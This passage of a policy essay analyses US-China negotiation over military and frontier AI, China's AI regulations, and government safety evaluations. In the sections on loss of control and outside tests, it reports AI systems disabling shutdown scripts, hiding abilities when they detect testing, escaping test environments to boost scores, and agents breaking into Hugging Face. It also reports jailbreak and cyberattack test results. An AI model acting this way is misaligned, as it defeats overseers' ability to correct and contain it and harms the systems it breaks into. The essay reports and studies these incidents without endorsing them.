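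The table supports the sceptics up to 2024. China was one of only eight countries to abstain when the United Nations' First Committee voted 164 to 5 for a resolution on autonomous weapons (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*), and it joined neither the American declaration nor the Seoul blueprint. After Trump returned to office, however, the United States became the more consistent objector. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that the United States, which had supported the resolution on military AI in 2024, opposed a similar one a year later, alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The First Committee approved that resolution by 166 votes to 5.

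In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but that it welcomed discussion of military AI outside the UN. A private understanding with Xi is consistent with that position.

The resolution on nuclear command is the closest of these texts to the Lima statement. Mexico proposed it, and the UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also takes note of the Lima statement and urges other countries to make similar declarations. The United States still voted against the resolution. China was not among the nine opponents listed by the United Nations. It must have abstained, because every nuclear-armed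 state either opposed the text or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

None of this means that Washington wants AI to launch missiles. Britain and France also voted no, even though the resolution quotes their own policy of human control. Nuclear powers generally resist letting other countries write rules for their arsenals. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt's delegate complained that they had turned their backs on the text despite Mexico's efforts to accommodate them. China's abstention is awkward because Beijing says the UN should have the central role in governing AI, but it wouldn't vote for a UN text that went somewhat further than what it had already promised Biden.

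At the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither China nor the United States endorsed the final document. At least one of them had signed at each earlier summit, as RSIS (2026) noted. Delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said strains between the United States and Europe had made some governments reluctant to sign joint agreements. Some other countries with nuclear weapons and large armies did endorse the document. Britain, France and Pakistan are among the 45 endorsing countries listed in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

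It seems that the Chinese and American governments both avoid broad written commitments on military AI, and that China was sometimes willing to sign when the wording was vague or narrow enough. China's refusal in Seoul doesn't prove that it will never accept limits, any more than the American refusals since 2025 prove that about the United States.

### What "human involvement" could mean

Neither government has explained which actions count as "major" or how much human participation is enough, as TechRadar points out in *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. The Czech portal volny.centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike.

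To see the difference, suppose a commander sends a swarm of armed drones to destroy air defences along a coast, and in one hour they find 120 possible targets. That is one every 30 seconds. The commander could be involved in at least three ways:

- **Approving the operation.** She sets the area, the hours and the types of target, and the software chooses what to hit. She makes one decision and the machines make 120.
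- **Approving each strike.** An officer looks at every target and presses a button before a drone fires. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop". If the officer does nothing, the drone doesn't attack.
- **Being able to stop a strike.** Each drone announces its target and fires ten seconds later unless an officer objects. This is a human "on the loop". If the officer is distracted or the enemy jams the radio link, the attack goes ahead.

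The commander launched the swarm in all of these cases, so they all fit Bessent's statement that no major operation should start without a human involved. Only the second clearly fits his statement about "any military decisions". The 2023 version of American policy on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve every strike. Washington could therefore change nothing and still argue that it had honoured the Shenzhen understanding.

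Even if a human must approve each strike, that approval might mean little in practice. An officer with 30 seconds to decide whether a blurred shape is a radar or a bus will probably trust the software, especially if it has been right so far that day. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

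The word "major" leaves another gap. Few people would call it a major military operation if an autonomous patrol boat fired on a coast guard vessel near Taiwan, but the incident could lead to one.

### Why neither side could tell

Satellite images let analysts count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person pressed a button before a drone fired. The same armed drone can operate under any of the three arrangements, and its owner could switch between them with a software update on the day a war starts. An inspector who saw the drone wait for human approval during a peacetime exercise therefore couldn't tell whether it would do so in wartime.

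Observing a weapon in combat wouldn't reliably show whether a human had approved its attacks either. An enemy might detect radio traffic between a drone and its base, but if the traffic was encrypted, it could be an officer's approval or just a video feed. A drone that lost its link and kept attacking might be acting on its own or striking a target that someone had approved an hour earlier. Very fast reactions would suggest that nobody had approved the individual shot, but slow ones wouldn't show that somebody had, since a programmer can add a delay. The attacker's own records might show who approved what, but the other side would have to obtain them and trust that nobody had altered them.

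The Chinese and American militaries both have reasons to reduce human involvement. Liao says the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. Waiting for an officer to approve each strike works against that aim. The United States is moving in a similar direction. Frudd reports that in September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly has introduced two bills intended to preserve human judgment and accountability, but Congress hasn't passed them.

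A pledge about individual strikes is therefore much harder to sustain than one about nuclear launches. A commander who insists on human approval for every drone strike might lose a battle to one who doesn't, whereas a president loses nothing by keeping the nuclear decision for himself. In the first payoff table, China had reason to keep a promise only if America caught more than one breach in three early enough to respond. For individual strikes, the chance of catching a breach from outside may be close to zero, so with those payoffs neither side could rely much on the other's promise.

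The pledge could still hold if each side came to fear its own autonomous weapons more than it valued the extra speed. Liao expects AI mistakes to keep costing lives until "a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He also says there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how such a mistake could start or worsen a war. American and Chinese officers could work through some of those scenarios together without revealing any software, and they would have to decide what "major" means to do so.

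## China's answer to the 2026 calls to slow AI development

The military pledges don't limit how fast either country develops AI. In the summer and autumn of 2026, people at the leading American companies called for slower AI development. Beijing's reaction is the strongest recent evidence that China will not accept mutual limits.

The first call was a petition in July, soon after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies urged the US government to help "pace" the industry, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026). Hajdari quotes no Chinese official who replied, but she writes that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down and suggests that it had little reason to. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the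 best Chinese one in March.

Beijing did respond to the second call, the essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published on 12 September.

### What Amodei asked of China and proposed against it

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to help build its successors, which was speeding up progress, and the attack on Hugging Face made him fear that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make AI systems safer. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days.

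Most of the plan concerns companies in democratic countries, but its last step is coordination with China. Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional, describes four levels of it in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. With the details that The Indian Express gives, they are roughly:

1. A ban on AI assistance for biological weapons.
2. Mandatory testing of powerful models before release, including for cyber and biological risks.
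3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI.
4. A full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

In the meantime, Amodei also wants the United States to keep its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He argues that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could create more room to negotiate limits later. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critique of Amodei's essay, explains that until then democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If they slowed further, Chinese projects could pull ahead, and Amodei thinks those projects would then be able "to militarily dominate democracies".

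This plan is coherent from an American point of view. A country with a large lead can be careful without falling behind, and a rival with few chips has more reason to bargain because it has less hope of winning. To Beijing, it looks like America is asking to negotiate after deliberately extending its lead for several years. Sinha counts three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

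Amodei's position hadn't softened by November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praised the new incident channel and again called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He described a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". So people who say that China refused to pause are saying it refused something that even Amodei doesn't recommend.

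### The replies from Beijing

On 14 September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the essay. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI, according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. He added, "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance".

That was a rebuke, but in the remarks that the Associated Press quotes, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace, and he didn't mention any of the four levels. He had reason to be irritable, because a few days earlier the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" copying of American models. He also had reason to be careful, because Xi was due to meet Trump ten days later.

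A Global Times editorial had been harsher the day before. It conceded that the essay might appear to be about global security, but called it "packed with containment provisions targeting China". In another passage, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newspaper accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

The editorial is good evidence of what Party-controlled media are allowed to say about Amodei, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese negotiators would accept. Some Western commentators have confused the two. Alberto, for example, writes that Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", although the phrase came from the newspaper. He then concludes from Xi's supposed answer and Trump's real one that the slowdown won't happen.

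The Western technology site The Decoder had already used the phrase in June, in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That article was about an earlier essay, in which Amodei proposed that democracies share supply chains with one another and deny their adversaries access. Readers with no ties to the Chinese state could also see containment in his proposals, because he openly wants to hold China back. He thinks this is necessary for safety, while the editorial writers treat safety as an excuse.

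### Why Chinese officials and scholars object

Chinese state media were making the containment argument long before anyone asked China to slow down. Global Times' *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy*, published in March 2025, accused Washington of trying to build a "technological iron curtain". The argument's age suggests that the suspicion is real, and also that the newspaper might have said much the same about a fairer proposal.

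Other Chinese writers suspect a commercial motive. Science and Technology Daily (2026), the newspaper of China's science ministry, attributed Anthropic's policies to "anxiety over market competition". It cited an analysis which found that generating 50 million tokens (fragments of text) with Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as with comparable OpenAI models, and dozens of times as much as with a Chinese competitor's. Scholars at Fudan University also examine the gap between American companies' safety claims and their interests. Commercial interest explains Amodei's proposals on chips fairly well, but it is a weaker explanation for his call to slow down American companies, including his own.

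The objection about chips is more serious. Lizzi Lee asked what safety cooperation would look like while Washington restricts China's computing power, and that question seems to have come up at the first official talks, in Geneva in 2024. People familiar with the talks told The Economist that the Chinese delegation refused to discuss AI safety until America lifted its controls on advanced chips (*AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*, 2026). American diplomats see this as a pattern, and point out that China broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan.

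If the account of Geneva is right, it supports the sceptics, because a government that thought the danger was urgent would be unlikely to refuse to discuss it over trade controls. But Beijing has since dropped that condition. In September 2026 it agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel while the controls were still in force, and Xi called in Shenzhen for more coordination on AI three days after Washington tightened them.

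Chips could still prevent an agreement on limits, because they matter much more there than in talks. If China and the United States stopped training larger models for a year and the deal then collapsed, the United States could restart faster because it has more chips, so China would take the greater risk by signing. Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a country that has better technology. He traces this to the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century, in which foreign powers forced China to open its ports and give up territory. Officials remember those treaties and are wary of any deal that might lock China into second place.

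Amodei wants to negotiate once the American lead has grown, but if Zhao is right, a larger lead would make any agreement look more like an unequal treaty. Bauschard sees a worse danger, that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that China might then act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American AI effort. Bessent, by contrast, believes the lead is why China agreed to talk at all. Bessent and Zhao may both be right, since China could be willing to talk because it is behind, yet refuse limits that would keep it there.

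China would still want to catch up even if it trusted Washington. Sinha discusses a model of an AI race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The two players can differ in ability, unlike those in the symmetrical payoff tables above. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. Sinha says this outcome disappears when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its supply of chips falls. He therefore thinks Amodei is relying on the wrong remedy. A simple model can't settle that, because a shortage of chips might still make the sprint fail. But it does suggest that an agreement would depend heavily on how dangerous Beijing believes AI to be.

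### Chinese support for limits

Some influential people in Beijing are worried about AI. In late April 2026 Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, spoke at an event in the US Capitol. They called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down, according to The Economist. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," Xue said. Neither man can commit the government, but Xue probably would not have said this in Washington, two weeks before a summit, if his superiors considered the idea disloyal.

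The Economist also reports that Chinese diplomats have floated the idea of "pausing" AI development, but it gives no terms, and these would matter a great deal. If both countries agreed never to train a model above a fixed level of ability, the leader would have to stop at that ceiling, and a Chinese company six months behind could keep working until it caught up. A speed limit like Amodei's would slow both sides and leave the gap between them. Beijing could favour a ceiling for reasons unrelated to safety, and it could reject a speed limit even if it shared all of Amodei's fears.

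Xi's repeated statements that AI must stay under human control and the state security minister's article on managing AI security risks are consistent with either kind of limit, or with none. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The minister's department handles counterintelligence, so he may have been thinking of foreign hackers at least as much as of AI escaping human control.

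Ryan Fedasiuk, a former official in the Biden administration, thinks that China's stated concerns are a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad". Some evidence from Chinese laboratories supports his view. The documents that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with its V4 model in April 2026 left out safeguards that are common in American laboratories. The Economist offers more innocent explanations, including that Chinese models may not yet be powerful enough to pose the gravest risks and that their makers may lack the time and money to test them. China's rules for its own companies are better evidence of whether its concerns are sincere than its diplomats' speeches. Xue and Yi show only that people close to the government can argue publicly for slowing down, and nobody has shown that they have persuaded Xi.

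### What China proposes instead

Xi set out his own plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in the city. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding document, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. No major Western democracy joined. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. Hajdari reports that he urged governments to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI.

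"AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country," he said, without naming the United States. The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper, also quotes his warning that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". At a later BRICS summit in New Delhi, he proposed a shared open-source community and cloud platform, which would give poorer countries an alternative to expensive Western systems.

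These proposals address access to AI, but Amodei is mainly worried about what AI might do, whoever has it. Training places and cheap models could be very valuable to Laos or Kazakhstan, but they wouldn't slow the development of a dangerous system. Neither Hajdari nor The Daily Jagran reports any limit on model capabilities in Xi's plan.

The plan would also help China compete. Di, a scholar who doesn't speak for the government, argues in *China's AI Strategy* that the country should use subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. His subtitle, *Encircling the Cities From the Countryside*, refers to Mao's strategy in the civil war. The US government is also competing for these customers. The day before Xi's speech, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats in a cable to promote American AI products and to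 describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and money.

Open-source development is harder to reconcile with safety limits than the rest of Xi's plan. Once a company publishes a model's trained parameters, it can't recall them, which is why American officials worry that terrorists and criminals will use Chinese models. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that openness makes AI safer because outside researchers can find flaws and build defences. His argument is stronger for ordinary software flaws than for a model that can help design a pathogen, because researchers who find that ability can't remove it from copies already downloaded. Under an agreement with America, China could continue to publish weaker models, but it would need to test the strongest ones before release and keep some private.

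### The Chinese case against American good faith

Chinese writers have their own evidence that the United States won't cooperate. Fudan University describes how US restrictions on Chinese technology have kept growing. They mostly targeted particular companies and transactions in Trump's first term, then became a broader system under Biden. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that a concession on AI safety would prevent further restrictions.

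In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to check its users' nationality, so it took the models offline everywhere. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a column in the state newspaper China Daily, compared the order to Cold War tactics. An American account, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, is also unflattering. It describes the security concerns behind the order as "undefined" and mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, "presumably against China and Iran".

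The careers of the people involved could also make China suspicious. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American side in Geneva with Seth Center, later joined Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 and recommended the one in which democracies hold a "commanding lead". A Chinese diplomat who heard Chhabra discuss shared risks in Geneva and then read his testimony might wonder whether he had come to talk about safety or to help keep China behind, though he may sincerely want both safety talks and chip controls, as many Americans do.

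Trump's statements have given Beijing the strongest support for its position. Within three days of Amodei's essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". He went further on 19 November, in a speech against "globalist regulation" at an APEC session chaired by Xi. He told the leaders there that "Americans invented SI" and that the United States would not allow "anything to control or stifle SI". Trump did say that the technology needed watching. But if a Chinese president had made the same speech in Miami, even with that caveat, people in Washington would be quoting it as proof that Beijing will never accept limits.

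Most of this record shows America trying to stay ahead, as China is too. It doesn't prove that America would break an agreement.

### An offer that no American government has made

Guo's reply to Amodei's essay is very weak evidence about whether China would accept a limit on frontier AI. Amodei asked for tighter chip controls now and limits later. A Chinese government that would never accept a limit would have condemned the essay, but so would one willing to accept an equal limit if Washington eased its chip controls.

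China made no counter-offer, which is more revealing. After Trump had rejected a slowdown, Beijing could have publicly offered to accept a ban on AI help with biological weapons, or to match an American limit on the speed of AI development in return for chips. Either offer would have required little sacrifice and embarrassed Washington. Xi could also have proposed a limit in Shanghai, where he controlled the agenda. His failure to do so is some evidence that he doesn't want one, or at least that he cares more about access and growth. It isn't strong evidence, because governments seldom bargain in public with the head of a foreign company, and Chinese diplomats may have said more in private when they raised a pause.

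Neither camp says much about the possibility that China might accept limits only if the chip controls end, while the United States might refuse to end them under any circumstances. There would then be no agreement, and to an American official this would look exactly like a Chinese refusal, even though Washington could change the outcome by ending the controls.

A ban on AI assistance for biological weapons would be the easiest offer to test, because it wouldn't slow either country down or require any change in the chip rules. A Chinese refusal would therefore badly weaken the case for cooperation. Acceptance would be much weaker evidence that Beijing would agree to limit the pace of AI development. Washington could test that more convincingly by first imposing such a limit on its own companies, as Amodei now proposes in his outline for American legislation. It could then offer to keep the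 limit for as long as China observed the same one.

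## China's own AI rules and safety institutions

Beijing hasn't offered Washington a limit on frontier AI, but it has restricted its own companies without any foreign government asking it to. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world. That makes it hard to argue that China doesn't care about AI safety, but critics can still argue that its rules ignore the most important dangers. For example, a government could regulate chatbots strictly and still do nothing about a model that helps terrorists design a biological weapon.

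### One chatbot's route to release

In China, AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must join a national register, and regulators apply this rule to almost every public chatbot. A company that has trained its own model applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. If it builds its app on a model that another company has already registered, it needs only a simpler local registration.

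Before applying, the company has to test its model. TC260, the standards committee that works under the Cyberspace Administration, published pass marks in 2024 and later turned them into a national standard. They cover 31 risks. The first group concerns "core socialist values" and includes calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company must:

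- write at least 2,000 test questions, check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, and find at least 90% of them acceptable;
- show that the chatbot refuses at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse;
- show that it refuses no more than 5% of the questions it ought to answer, including some about China's history and political system.

The last requirement stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that avoids every difficult subject.

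A 90% pass mark allows 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. That is tolerable if they are clumsy remarks about a minority, but one accurate set of instructions for making a nerve agent could be a disaster. To find out whether a model can give such help, testers would have to let experts try hard to extract it, and a single success would matter more than the model's average score.

Once the start-up has approval, it must display the model's name and registration number prominently in the app. It must also label the chatbot's output. Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data that other platforms can detect.

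The register had 988 services at the end of June 2026, according to Yicai's *988 Generative AI Services Registered by 30 June* (2026). By the end of October it had 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration's *Announcement on Registered Generative AI Services* (2026), an increase of about two a day. Another 955 apps had registered locally. These numbers show that the process reaches most of the industry, but not how strict it is, because the announcement doesn't give the number of applications that regulators rejected.

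If the start-up skips all this, regulators can order it to correct the problem or suspend its service. Fines come mostly from other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised that law's maximum fine for the most serious breaches to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). A company the size of Alibaba would hardly notice the fine, and would care much more about having to take a popular app offline. The amendments also added the law's first article on AI, which promises state support for research, along with ethics rules, risk monitoring and oversight, but doesn't set any test that a model must pass.

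In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against companies that had failed to register, filtered content poorly or left off labels. By early July it had removed more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents and suspended more than 26,000 accounts, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign*. It had also deleted over 6 million pieces of information and nine open-source datasets. The published totals don't separate the offences, so many of the 14,000 products may have been small apps that lacked a registration number. Huawei reported that its app store now checks registration and labels, and the developer MiniMax reported that it blocks attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the campaign (2026).

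### Which dangers the rules address

| Danger | Requirements | Guidance and drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | Registration, tests before release, removal of banned material | Safety frameworks list threats to ideology |
| Harm to consumers | Labels, and rules on human-like AI since July 2026 | Safety frameworks cover dependence and job losses |
| Weapons and cyberattack | General bans on illegal content | Advice to remove weapons data from training |
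| Loss of human control | A May 2026 policy on agents | Safety frameworks, and a mandatory standard in preparation |

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls political control the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and employment as secondary concerns. This control affects the answers users get. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites tests in which Chinese models refused or evaded questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Xi Jinping, or repeated the official line.

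The rules on human-like AI are harder to explain as censorship. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that offer a continuing emotional relationship. Ordinary customer service bots and work assistants are exempt, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *China Implements Measures on Human-like AI Services* (2026). The list of forbidden conduct begins with politics, including content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. But it also forbids encouraging self-harm, flattering users excessively, making them emotionally dependent, and manipulating them into bad decisions, according to Guo Qian's *New Rules on Human-like AI Services Take Effect* (2026).

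Companies in China can't offer AI virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and they must submit a safety assessment once they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, as Zhang and Cai (2026) explain in *In Force From Today*. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other kinds of human-like AI services, according to AFPBB News' *China to Ban Virtual Partners for Minors From July*.

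On the day these rules took effect, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen closed the feature that let users build their own agents. Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. In *Rules on Human-like AI Take Effect* (Song and Wen, 2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, said the companies were worried about the cost of compliance and about what regulators would count as "emotional" interaction. He expects the rules to have little effect on AI agents in general. Still, Beijing made three of its largest technology companies give up a consumer product because of a danger to users, and it did so without foreign pressure, which is good evidence that it cares about this kind of harm.

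China's rules are much weaker on weapons. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, warned that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive material on those subjects out of their training data. This was a real advance on the 2024 version, but the framework isn't binding. It also warned that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but proposed only assessing the flaws more carefully. Sheehan and Singer find that answer unsatisfying. Pre-release testing may not cover open-source models either, because it applies to services for the Chinese public, and a company that posts a model's parameters on a foreign website isn't obviously offering such a service.

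Policy on loss of control has moved fastest. In 2024 TC260 treated the danger as remote, saying it couldn't rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later it described how a sudden leap in intelligence might lead to a loss of control, and recommended "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) describes things that models had already done. Some had disabled shutdown scripts to keep working. Others had detected that they were being tested and hidden their abilities, or had broken out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores, much as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

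Some of this concern has reached policy. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI says it would be the first in the world. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard, describes both steps.

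An appendix to the new framework suggests what the standard might contain. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean column, compares it to a personnel system in which each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves its high-risk actions, and its credentials are cancelled when it is taken out of use. Those measures would help against an agent that makes mistakes or strays beyond its task, but less against a model that could deceive the person approving its actions, a danger that TC260 describes.

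Earlier frameworks are a reason to take the latest one seriously. TC260 published a plan for technical standards four months after the first version, and within a year some of those standards, on labelling, were in force. Standards for agents may follow in the same way. But the new framework also calls innovation and development the "first priority", and it lists export controls by "individual countries" among the safety risks because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. Talks with the United States on the framework's full list of risks would therefore include American trade policy.

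### An association without inspectors

China introduced its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), just before an international summit in Paris in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that other governments' institutes had been forming a network, and nobody knew who would represent China. CnAISDA took on that role. Its prominent members include Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, who spoke in the US Capitol in April 2026, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

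CnAISDA is a network of existing research centres, not a government agency. Its official address and phone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the last word of its Chinese name means "network". Canada and France chose similar structures. The British AI Security Institute, by contrast, is part of the government and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The smaller American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Both test models directly, but neither can stop a company from releasing one.

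China's Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the market, but the tests it requires are mainly about content. Many of the Chinese scholars who understand catastrophic risk belong instead to CnAISDA, which can advise and publish but can't inspect companies. In the US and UK, such experts work inside government but depend on companies to cooperate.

Scholars at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and that China's domestic motivation to address catastrophic risks might be limited. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, predicted that a new world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for safety diplomacy. Xi launched such an organisation in Shanghai in July 2026. If the prediction is right, China's best-known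 safety experts could lose influence just as negotiators in the talks with Washington begin to need them.

It isn't clear which Chinese body would run technical exchanges with the Americans. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names eight that deal with the subject, from the Cyberspace Administration to the military. It finds similar confusion in Washington, where several agencies are competing for control and the evaluation process that Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary.

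### What outside tests have found

Chinese developers publish much less about dangerous abilities than the leading American companies do. DeepSeek's documents for its V4 model, for example, left out common safeguards. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave grades in the D range to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), the three Chinese companies in its safety index. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best American grade, which was only a C+. Meta and xAI did about as badly as the Chinese companies, so poor transparency is not limited to China.

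There are exceptions outside the big companies. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, including biological misuse and loss of control. The laboratory also tested a range of models against it, so Chinese researchers know how to run such tests.

The most detailed government test results come from Britain and America. In 2025 America's CAISI reported security shortcomings and censorship in DeepSeek's models. When its testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI belongs to a government that wants the world to buy American AI, so it has an interest in the result, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to bias.

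In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, could carry out cyberattacks. They tested it on 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running code of its own choosing on the target, whereas the best American models did so on about 20 of the flaws. K3 did better on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

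The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network. The institutes had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with safeguards on, so these scores don't show that the American models are more dangerous to the public. More worryingly, K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot was about to release it as an open-weight model. Researchers later said that K3 had also got out of a British test environment. Moonshot didn't respond when Reuters asked about it.

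The result weakens one of the more innocent explanations for missing safeguards, that Chinese models aren't yet powerful enough to need them. That argument was reasonable in April, when CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). It is less convincing for a model that can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network by itself. There is some support for Jensen Huang's point that openness helps defenders. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models had proved less useful. But a company can give defenders a capable model without releasing it to everyone.

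### Censorship or real concern

Critics conclude that the Chinese system exists to control speech, and that its warnings about catastrophe are voluntary and mostly for show. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, argues that political requirements are increasingly part of the design of Chinese AI systems. This reading explains the 31 risks and the order of almost every list of forbidden content. It also explains why a company can be punished for a chatbot that discusses Tiananmen, while nobody seems to have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3.

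*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) takes the opposite view. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published the first edition, a three-page collection of statements, in July 2026. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a strong interest in showing that China would cooperate. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, said in 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Yi Zeng told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

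The memo is thin evidence. Nearly all the statements in it come from speeches to foreigners, international documents or scholars who don't speak for the government, and Yi Zeng appears in four of the October edition's 13 entries. MIRI doesn't examine China's domestic rules or how well regulators enforce them. The memo's best addition since July is a quotation from Framework 3.0, in which TC260 says that AI's ability to improve itself "demands attention and vigilance".

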